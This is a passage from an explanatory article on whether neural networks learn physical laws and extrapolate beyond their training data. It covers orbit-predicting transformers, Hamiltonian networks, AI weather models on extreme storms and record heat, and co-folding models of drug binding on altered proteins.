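The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the star's pull. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.980, 0.199) in one step. A straight line would take it next to (0.960, 0.397). Adding the pull gives (0.921, 0.389), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A network that predicts well from two positions has to compute this correction or something equivalent.

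The model could predict the third position from the first two here because GM was 1 for every orbit. Vafa and colleagues used stars of different masses, so the same two positions can lead to different third ones.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian force. It does not overturn the earlier result, because they trained different models on simpler data and did not repeat the fine-tuning on forces. The experiment also relied heavily on what the researchers already knew about physics. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current position and velocity, and they knew to look for the force. They point out that their method can find only quantities that someone thinks to test.

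They supplied the form of the law but not the inverse-square rule, and the network learned from the orbits how the pull varies with distance. It had less help than the network in some earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, which recovered the law of gravity with Newton's laws of motion built in.

The networks given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than those given two, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the model that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would extrapolate better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their training orbits covered distances from 0.1 to 3.6, and limiting the input to two positions does not determine the force outside that range.

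### Symmetry covers angles but not distances

Rocha and colleagues tested an inverse-square rule at new distances, using *rotation-invariant* networks, whose output cannot change when the input is rotated around the center. Each network computed the distance r = √(x² + y²) exactly, discarded the angle, and passed r to an ordinary network that had to learn the rule from examples.

The error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at angles that were not in the training data. At new distances it rose to 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks without the symmetry. A point at a new angle but a familiar distance gives the learned part an input it was trained on. A new distance puts the input outside the training range, where the learned part continues in a straight line while the inverse-square curve bends.

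The symmetry therefore guarantees that the output is the same at every angle, but not that it is correct at any given distance. Rocha and colleagues generalize this into a rule for inspecting a design before running it: the limits of a fitted component also apply to any result computed with it. Here, the fitted component affects how the output varies with distance but cannot make it vary with angle.

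A designer can extend the guarantee by taking logarithms, but must know or correctly guess that the force follows a power of the distance. Taking logarithms turns F = k/r² into log F = log k − 2 log r, a straight line with slope −2, so a network that receives log r and predicts log F only has to continue that line.

### Conserving energy on the wrong path

Physicists can also describe motion with a single function H, the *Hamiltonian*, which gives the energy for each position q and momentum p. The slopes of H determine the motion:

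rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

A *Hamiltonian neural network* learns H from examples and uses these equations to predict the motion. Along the predicted path, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. This holds for any H, including one the network has learned wrongly. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the design, noted that the conserved quantity is close to the true energy but not identical.

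Suppose the true energy of a weight on a spring is (p² + q²)/2, but the network has learned 1.05 times that. The network predicts that the weight moves through the right positions, but 5% too fast. The learned energy stays exactly constant, and in this case so does the true energy. Yet after ten true oscillations, the network has predicted ten and a half, so it puts the weight at the opposite end of its path.

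Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, measured a milder version of this with a simulated pendulum. They trained a Hamiltonian neural network on motion lasting 10 units of time and used it to predict motion up to 100 units, about 16 swings. The largest error in the true energy stopped growing early and stayed at about 0.0002, but the squared error in the trajectory grew about 330-fold between times 5 and 100. An ordinary network of similar size still did much worse, with an energy error 42 times as large and a trajectory error 16 times as large at time 100.

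Conservation can also keep a system inside its training range. A pendulum with constant energy repeats the same loop of positions and speeds. If the loop that the network predicts lies within the training range, so does every later state, however long the simulation runs. This does not help when a pendulum starts with more energy than any in training. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (2026) found that the errors of standard Hamiltonian networks increased at such energies, while a modified design stayed accurate.

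Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, found that conservation helped less in more complicated systems, such as chains of pendulums. In these systems, the error in the true energy kept growing, and Hamiltonian networks conserved energy no better than ordinary networks with equally accurate trajectories. One reason is that training fits the slopes of H, where small errors can add up to a large error in H itself. Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from a simpler assumption, that velocity changes position and forces change velocity. Liu and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they limited the input to two positions.

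### What a constant quantity leaves open

For a planet orbiting a star of known mass, the energy determines the length of the ellipse. *Angular momentum*, which for a planet of unit mass is xv_y − yv_x, then determines how elongated the ellipse is. The two together still do not determine which way the ellipse points or where the planet is on it. A forecast can therefore have exactly the right energy and angular momentum and put the planet on the wrong side of the star. (Physical balance in storm forecasts raises a similar problem.)

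Constant angular momentum is also weak evidence for the law of gravity. Angular momentum per unit mass changes at the rate xa_y − ya_x, where a is the acceleration. If the force points toward the star, then a_x = −kx and a_y = −ky for some k, so the rate is −kxy + kxy = 0. This holds whether the force falls with the square of the distance, falls with the cube, or grows, so constant angular momentum confirms only that the force points along the line to the star.

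Kemunto and colleagues also tested Hamiltonian networks on orbits in three dimensions. After about 1.6 orbits, the energy error was one eighth of an ordinary network's. Angular momentum, which the design does not force to stay constant, drifted by about 0.18 from starting values near 1. The mean squared error in the trajectory was 0.61, compared with 3.27 for the ordinary network, but 0.61 is still large for orbits that start at a radius of about 1.

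Christou and colleagues compared several ways of adding physical structure to their orbit transformer. The table gives results for 128-step predictions on 16 new systems, averaged over three training runs. One version also learned to predict angular momentum during training. The "relative" version predicted changes in a planet's position relative to its star, and the "pairwise" version added a component that uses the distances and relative motions between bodies. Lower is better in both columns.

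| Version | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, with angular momentum in training | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Training on angular momentum improved both measures in all three runs. The pairwise version had the most accurate positions even though its angular momentum drifted more than the relative version's, so ranking the two by angular momentum alone would have put the less accurate one first.

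It is also unclear how much of the improvement in the second row came from conservation. The angular momentum labels contain information about velocities and masses that the plain model never received. When the researchers gave that information to both models, the average error was 0.23 without angular momentum training and 0.14 with it, but the training helped in only three of five runs. Angular momentum training also beat training on a comparable non-conserved quantity in only three of five runs.

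## Forecasting storms and heat beyond the record

Physicists know the laws behind the weather well, though no formula for it is as short as Newton's law of gravity. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations of motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture pass between them. The same equations apply to winds of 8 and 80 meters per second, so the calculation doesn't change when a storm or heatwave exceeds the historical record.

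AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining observations with a physics-based model. The neural network typically takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state six hours later. A five-day forecast takes 20 runs, with each output becoming the next input. This is thousands of times faster than a physics-based forecast. But the network contains no equations of motion, so its forecast for a storm stronger than any in its training data depends on how the rule it learned from weaker storms extends to stronger ones.

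### Training a model without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by deleting strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022. (A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.)

Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). The researchers deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5 of the five-category hurricane scale. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by deleting samples at random while keeping the strong storms. Two further sets left out strong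 storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth set was complete. They trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random weights, for 25 in all.

The researchers tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, the threshold they used for Category 5. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

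One of the storms was 2023's Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. The networks trained on the complete set and on the random control predicted this strengthening, though about a day late, and in nearly all their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hPa. In all 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Because these forecasts agreed with each other, comparing them would not have revealed the error.

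The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted some of the early strengthening. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, the networks predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the way Kang and colleagues' networks drifted towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation became unstable.

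Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Networks trained on the random control set did about as well as those trained on the complete set, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

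However, the deletions may have taught the networks to stall. Because training used short sequences, the researchers also had to delete the two samples covering the 12 hours before each drop below 988 hPa. The remaining data included storms that reached 990 hPa and leveled off, but none that were about to pass 988. A network that predicts stalling near 988 hPa has therefore learned a real pattern in its training data. Any historical record also has a limit, set by its strongest storm, but few storms come close to it. The experiment is strong evidence that training on weak storms did not teach FourCastNet how strong storms behave, though the cutoff may have made the stalling more pronounced than it would be at the edge of the real record.

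### Strong storms from another ocean

These networks' training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapor condenses, and their strongest winds blow near the center. Storms at higher latitudes work differently and can combine very low pressure with light winds. A check of each variable's range would not have flagged a Category 5 storm's pressure, even though the training data contained no tropical storm with that pressure.

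Training on strong tropical storms from one ocean did help networks forecast them in another. The western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the strong storms deleted from the main training set, and the North Atlantic for about 9%. Networks trained without strong storms from one of these regions still predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, often to well below 970 hPa. They performed worse overall than the fully trained networks, but those trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained networks on 3 of the 13 storms in that region.

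Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. This suggests that FourCastNet had learned something about strong tropical storms that it could apply in a new place. In a later summary for applied mathematicians, Sun and colleagues report that other AI models show similar transfer for extreme rainfall. This kind of extrapolation extends the location of an event but not its strength, unlike the extrapolation that failed.

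### A missing balance of forces

Above the layer of air near the ground, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy an equation known as gradient-wind balance:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here, V is the wind speed around the center, r is the distance from the center, g is gravitational acceleration, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, which dips towards the center, and ∂Z/∂r is the slope of that surface. At 20 degrees latitude, f is about 0.00005 per second. For a wind of 50 meters per second at 50 kilometers from the center, the right side is 0.05 + 0.0025, which gives a slope of about 5.4 meters per kilometer. For a wind of 70 meters per second at the same distance, the slope is about 10.4 meters per kilometer.

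The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometers of the center. The fully trained networks did no better than those trained without strong storms, within the range of uncertainty. The fully trained networks therefore forecast strong storms fairly well even though their forecasts violate a basic physical relationship.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing balance was not the main reason for the failure on strong storms, and that enforcing it might not help. The equation supports this conclusion because it holds at both 50 and 70 meters per second, so a forecast can satisfy it exactly and still predict a storm that is much too weak.

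Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested two newer Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, on cyclones from 2025. The forecast winds were too weak and the central pressures too high, but stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as consistently as in ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather. The rank correlations were −0.84 and −0.83 for the two models, compared with −0.88 for ECMWF's estimates.

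### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Removing storms from the training data and retraining a model takes a lot of computation. Researchers can use less by testing existing models on weather that broke records after the models' training data ended. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this in an August 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

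The researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In the data for 2020, they counted 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. A heatwave that covers many cells or lasts several days counts as many cases.

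One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. In record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), with the greatest advantage at short lead times. The AI models forecast too few records. They also forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

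Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and they expect models that forecast probabilities to have the same problem because they learn from the same data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), coauthor Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

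### Why even an ideal forecast looks too mild

The three AI models produce one number for each place and time, and they are trained to keep their average error small. If the score is squared error, the best single number is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that such a forecast must look too mild on days selected because they turned out to be extreme.

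Suppose the local record is 40 °C and, given the best available information, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The ideal forecast of the mean is 41 °C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. The table shows what happens if we keep only the days that ended up above some cutoff.

| Days kept | Share of days | Average temperature on those days | Average error of the forecast |
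|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 41.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 84% | 41.3 | −0.3 |
| Above 41 °C | 50% | 41.8 | −0.8 |
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 | −1.5 |
| Above 43 °C | 2% | 43.4 | −2.4 |

The forecast is 41 in every row. The error grows because each higher cutoff discards the cooler days that had balanced the hotter ones. The forecast has no cap, yet it shows the same growing underprediction that Zhang and colleagues found.

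A forecast of the average can also predict too few records. If the expected temperature is 39.5 °C and nothing else changes, there is a 31% chance of breaking the record. But the forecast is always 39.5 °C, so it never predicts a record on such days.

HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so averaging does not smooth away its extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared it with the average of 50 runs of ECMWF's physics-based model. HRES predicted higher temperatures than that average in more than 80% of record heat cases, and its errors in those cases were much smaller. Averaging therefore makes even physics-based forecasts look worse on record days, though the 50 runs also used a coarser grid than HRES.

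Selecting cases by their extreme outcomes can distort a comparison, so Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. This is a good response to the objection, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the result of such a test can depend on which data are treated as the truth.

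Selection also matters less in the storm experiment, because all the networks were tested on the same storms. Sun and colleagues chose storms that turned out to be extreme, and even their fully trained networks somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. But selection alone can't explain why the networks trained without strong storms did so much worse.

### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the current weather are both estimates that contain errors, not direct observations. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 31 kilometers, and the operational estimate comes from a newer version on a grid of about 9 kilometers. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared the two for 2020 on a common, coarser grid. Only about a third of the heat records in ERA5 also exceeded the record in the operational estimate.

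In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the operational estimate it starts from. This is standard practice, and it avoids penalizing a model for differences between the datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored every model against both datasets. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of two-day forecasts on the same ERA5 records, in °C for heat and meters per second for wind.

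| Record | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | Operational estimate | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | Operational estimate | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Changing the reference reversed the ranking for both heat and cold. The standard practice amounts to comparing HRES's 0.87 with the AI models' 1.42 to 1.48. HRES had the smallest error for wind with either reference, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is better supported there. However, the wind result still comes from selecting records that occurred, which favors HRES over a forecast of the average.

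Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove that advantage. They used the same statistical method to turn each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, based on what had happened when the model gave higher or lower numbers. If a model forecasts 38 °C whenever the temperature reaches 40 °C, this method corrects the error. After the correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, even at thresholds for record-breaking weather. But the method was fitted to the same outcomes used to score it, so the corrected forecasts used information from the records they were supposed to predict. The study shows that the AI models' output contained useful information about extremes, but not that the models could forecast a new record unaided.

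### Ensembles that forecast probabilities

A fairer comparison uses models that produce a range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs 50 simulations that start from slightly different conditions. Newer AI models also generate dozens of different forecasts. If 15 of 50 runs exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%.

The *Brier score* of such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if there is a record and 0.09 if there isn't, and lower is better. Because days without records are scored too, the Brier score penalizes false alarms as well as missed records. A related score adds up the Brier scores for exceeding each temperature beyond the record, so it also measures how well the forecast predicts the size of a new record.

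Van Velthoven and colleagues used this second score to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on 2022 weather. For two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better on record heat and 34% to 41% better on record cold. For ten-day forecasts, they scored only 2% to 10% better on record heat and 9% to 17% better on record cold.

For wind, three of the four AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's at two days, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. The three ensembles' lead also shrank for records that exceeded the old ones by more. At ten days, for winds at least two local standard deviations beyond the record, two of the three were about 5% worse than ECMWF's, and only ArchesWeatherGen remained better throughout.

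The AI ensembles' lead on heat grew with the margin above the record, reaching 55% to 62% at two days for heat at least two standard deviations above it. This evidence is limited, because only 28 cases exceeded the record by that much and some probably came from the same heatwaves. Also, most of the improvement came from avoiding false alarms, because ECMWF's ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's newer model may explain part of this excess. The gains on records that occurred were clearer for cold. For the most extreme cold, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had an average penalty on those records about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

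Wessel and colleagues also studied 2022, but only heat, and checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational estimate. In three-day forecasts of whether a record would be broken, the Brier score was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 and 21% better for GenCast than for the physics-based ensemble. Statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, but it was still worse than both. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every run of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

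In at least 83% of record cases, one or more of WeatherNext 2's forecasts reached or exceeded the record-breaking temperature. This is direct evidence against a hard cap at the local record.

The choice of reference mattered here too. Measured against ERA5, both AI ensembles fell behind the physics-based ensemble on the Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, whose data neither AI model had trained on directly. For station records at three days, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble and GenCast was 7% better, so the advantage held but was smaller.

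These studies show that AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as the leading physics-based ensemble. This refutes the broad claim that AI forecasts fail beyond local records, although the results for wind are mixed. Both studies cover a single year, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation beyond the training data.

### A local record may be familiar elsewhere

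Weather that sets a record in one place is often ordinary elsewhere. In July 2022, the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, but ERA5 contains many examples of such heat in other countries. A network that applies what it learned in one place to another may therefore not need to extrapolate to a new temperature. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because similar events had occurred in other regions.

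Local records are also common. If the climate were stable and each year independent of the others, the hottest of 40 Julys at a given place would be equally likely to fall in any of the 40 years, so the last one would have a 1 in 40 chance of setting a record. With 244,450 land cells and 12 months, we would expect about 73,000 new monthly heat records in the last year. Global warming makes such records more frequent.

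In a stable climate, the process that produced the training data would keep producing local records, so a new record would not be out-of-distribution even though it exceeds every earlier value at that place. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

Sun and colleagues' main experiment removed strong tropical storms in all oceans from the training data, so the networks had no similar examples to learn from. When the data still included strong storms from other oceans, the networks could learn from those. The record-heat studies are closer to this second case, because their AI models trained on weather from the whole world. Those models' success is therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure. The evidence so far supports transfer between places with similar physics much better than extrapolation to a kind of event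 entirely missing from the data.

### Forecasts of real hurricanes

AI models now forecast hurricane paths very well. In Chalumeau and colleagues' study, FGN gave better probabilities for storm locations than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. In the 2026 season up to September 6, Google DeepMind's model had smaller average track errors than all other publicly available guidance and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

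Storm intensity has been harder to predict than track. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to a grid too coarse for the storm's core and to training that smooths out the strongest winds. The strongest winds are also too weak in ERA5, so a network can reproduce this training data perfectly and still underestimate real storms.

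These problems cause errors even for storms of a familiar strength, so weak forecast winds alone are not evidence of a failure to extrapolate. The problems can also be reduced without new physics. ECMWF trained a second system to predict and correct the first one's errors. *DaYu-TC* (2026) describes a more detailed regional model that takes in global forecasts. Without retraining, it reduced the wind errors of three other AI models by 23% to 29% on 16 Pacific storms.

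Google DeepMind trained its WeatherNext Cyclones model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The storm records gave it better information about storm strength than ERA5 alone. The results appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and size are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses a 28-kilometer grid, about as coarse as the one ECMWF blames for its own model's weak storms. The developers say they don't fully understand why such a coarse grid is enough.

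Hurricane Melissa, one of three Category 5 hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season, strengthened rapidly before it struck Jamaica. Google DeepMind says its model helped the National Hurricane Center predict both the strengthening and the landfall. NOAA, the center's parent agency, ranks the model as the best performer on Melissa's track, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. Rapid strengthening remained difficult to predict that season, and the center reports that errors in its official intensity forecasts were larger than their five-year average.

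These forecasts of real, dangerous storms matter more to people in a hurricane's path than a test with deleted data. But they do not repeat Sun and colleagues' test, because WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on historical storms that included Category 5 ones. Its success with Melissa shows that it can forecast a new storm of a rare but familiar kind. To find out whether it could do so without such examples, researchers would have to remove the strong storms from its training data and train it again. FourCastNet needed relatively little computing to train, but Sun and colleagues' 25 networks still took about a week each on four graphics processors, or roughly 700 processor-days in total.

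Adding training examples may be more useful to forecasters. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and adding these storms to the training data. An AI model trained this way would no longer have to extrapolate to storms of that strength, but its forecasts would depend on how realistic the simulated storms were.

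## Predicting how drugs bind to unfamiliar proteins

Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a pocket on a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Each amino acid has a side chain, and the side chains lining a pocket largely determine which molecules fit there and stay. Chemists call the small molecule a *ligand* and its position on the protein a *pose*. Knowing the pose helps them improve a drug, but measuring it is slow and expensive. Predictions would be most useful for new drug targets, which may resemble few of the proteins in the training data.

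A *co-folding model* takes a protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and returns coordinates for the atoms of both molecules. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, and Boltz and Chai-1 have similar designs. These models learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. According to *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), there are around 100,000 known structures of proteins with ligands, which is small for AI training.

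The program usually first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in an *alignment*. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution, so the alignment helps the model infer the protein's shape. The model then starts from random atom positions and refines them over many steps. Different random starts can give different poses, so researchers often generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

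To check a pose against experiment, researchers line up the predicted and measured proteins and find how far each ligand atom is from its measured position. If the distances are d₁ to dₙ, the root mean square deviation (RMSD) is

RMSD = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n)

A pose usually counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å), slightly longer than a typical carbon–carbon bond. If half the atoms are exactly right and the other half are off by 3 Å, the RMSD is about 2.1 Å and the pose fails. Some studies also require the distances between ligand and protein atoms to match the experiment closely.

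The confidence score is the model's estimate of its own accuracy. One version, *pLDDT*, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts how well the distances around each atom will match an experiment. Scores above 70 count as confident and those above 90 as very confident. Another version, *ipTM*, rates the fit between protein and ligand. The models learned to produce these scores from known structures, so the scores can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

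### Pockets that should no longer hold the ligand

On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 gets 80.5% of poses within 2 Å, or 93.2% if given the pocket's location, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. AutoDock Vina, an older program that scores poses with a physics-inspired formula, reaches only about 60% even when given that location. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether the newer models' accuracy comes from learning the forces between atoms.

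The first test used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged side chains help hold it in the protein's binding pocket. The researchers changed all eleven amino acids whose side chains touch ATP and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom.

In one test, they replaced all eleven amino acids with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the side chains that had held ATP. All four models still placed ATP where it had been. In another, they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which has a bulky ring. Two models left ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it nearby. Finally, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity, and the models again put ATP in its old place. In the last two tests, several predictions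 had atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the tests on a complex outside that data, MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models predicted the original pose correctly and barely changed it after any of the alterations. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, never found a good pose. The researchers then altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For each type of change, AlphaFold 3 kept the original pose in more than half of the complexes it had predicted correctly before the change.

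They also altered ligands, for example by adding methyl groups to glucose, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. They ran detailed physical simulations of the CDK2 and glucose cases to find out what should happen. The table compares some of the results.

| Case | Time bound in simulation | Predicted poses |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four in the pocket |
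| Side chains removed | 42% | All four in the pocket |
| Pocket filled | 0% | Two in the pocket, two shifted but nearby |
| Side chains reversed in character | 0% | Still in the original pocket |
| Glucose, unaltered | 91% | All four in the pocket |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Three little changed, Chai-1's moved out |

The simulations suggest that ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone when the pocket has no side chains, so the models were not clearly wrong about that case. Their predictions for the filled and reversed pockets are much stronger evidence of failure. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding correctly to the first methyl group, but in their own simulation that ligand stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon.

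AlphaFold 3 responded to some physical changes, though too weakly. It gradually moved glucose out of its pocket as the researchers added methyl groups, and it partly displaced a version of ATP with three positive charges. Lill's statement, quoted by Jacobs, that the models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before" therefore overstates the results.

This is partly because changing eleven amino acids has little effect on the database search. The search will probably return the same related proteins as before, leaving much of the models' input unchanged.

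### Proteins that keep their predicted shape

The predicted shape of the protein itself can be just as insensitive to mutations. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) changed between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins. They chose replacements meant to do the most damage, such as large polar amino acids in place of small water-repelling ones, and concentrated them near the middle of each chain. They compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for the mutated and original proteins.

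With 40% of the amino acids changed, single-chain proteins still had the same overall fold on average. The same was true of proteins without close relatives in the training data. AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly, and with 20% of the amino acids changed, its average score was still 0.62, above the usual 0.6 cutoff for a confident prediction.

ESMFold, which does not use alignments, changed its predictions much sooner, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins. This fits the idea that alignments make AlphaFold 3 less sensitive to mutations, but the two models also differ in other ways.

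Feldman and colleagues did not make the altered proteins, so nobody knows what shape each would take. They also altered 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch between folds, changing the regions involved in the switch. AlphaFold 3's predictions again changed little. This is closer to a real test, but nobody had tested these altered sequences in the laboratory either.

Many of the damaged proteins would probably have no stable shape, but AlphaFold 3 always predicts one. Almost all of its training structures are of stable, natural proteins, so it had little opportunity to learn what a protein that fails to fold looks like. Similarly, the arithmetic models had no training examples with zero as the answer.

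### Are altered proteins a fair test?

In the published *Peer Review File*, reviewers of the paper by Masters and colleagues raised several objections to such tests. One reviewer pointed out that the models were designed for proteins and ligands already known to bind, so it was unsurprising that they could not recognize pairs that don't.

Another reviewer noted that confidence in the first examples fell below 90 after the alterations, so a careful user would not have relied on the details. Masters and colleagues responded with results from the 285 complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the original pose after an alteration, compared with 78% before it. High confidence therefore did not reliably separate possible complexes from impossible ones. But these figures are for a cutoff of 80, so they don't show how well the reviewer's proposed cutoff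 of 90 would have worked.

The reviewer also asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding, but the researchers had only simulations. A quicker physical calculation gave misleading answers, rating the pocket filled with phenylalanine as a stronger binder of ATP than the original. Approximate physics, like learned models, can therefore fail these tests.

The tests are still a fair way to check whether a model has learned the forces involved, because two atoms can't occupy the same space in either an artificial protein or a natural one. But they provide little information about how often a model will fail on real drug targets, because those rarely differ so drastically from related proteins.

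Some evidence suggests that this weakness extends beyond artificial sequences to real mutations. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measured changes in shape after single amino acid substitutions. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 had similarly limited accuracy, particularly for mutations that strongly disturbed the protein.

### New complexes and familiar poses

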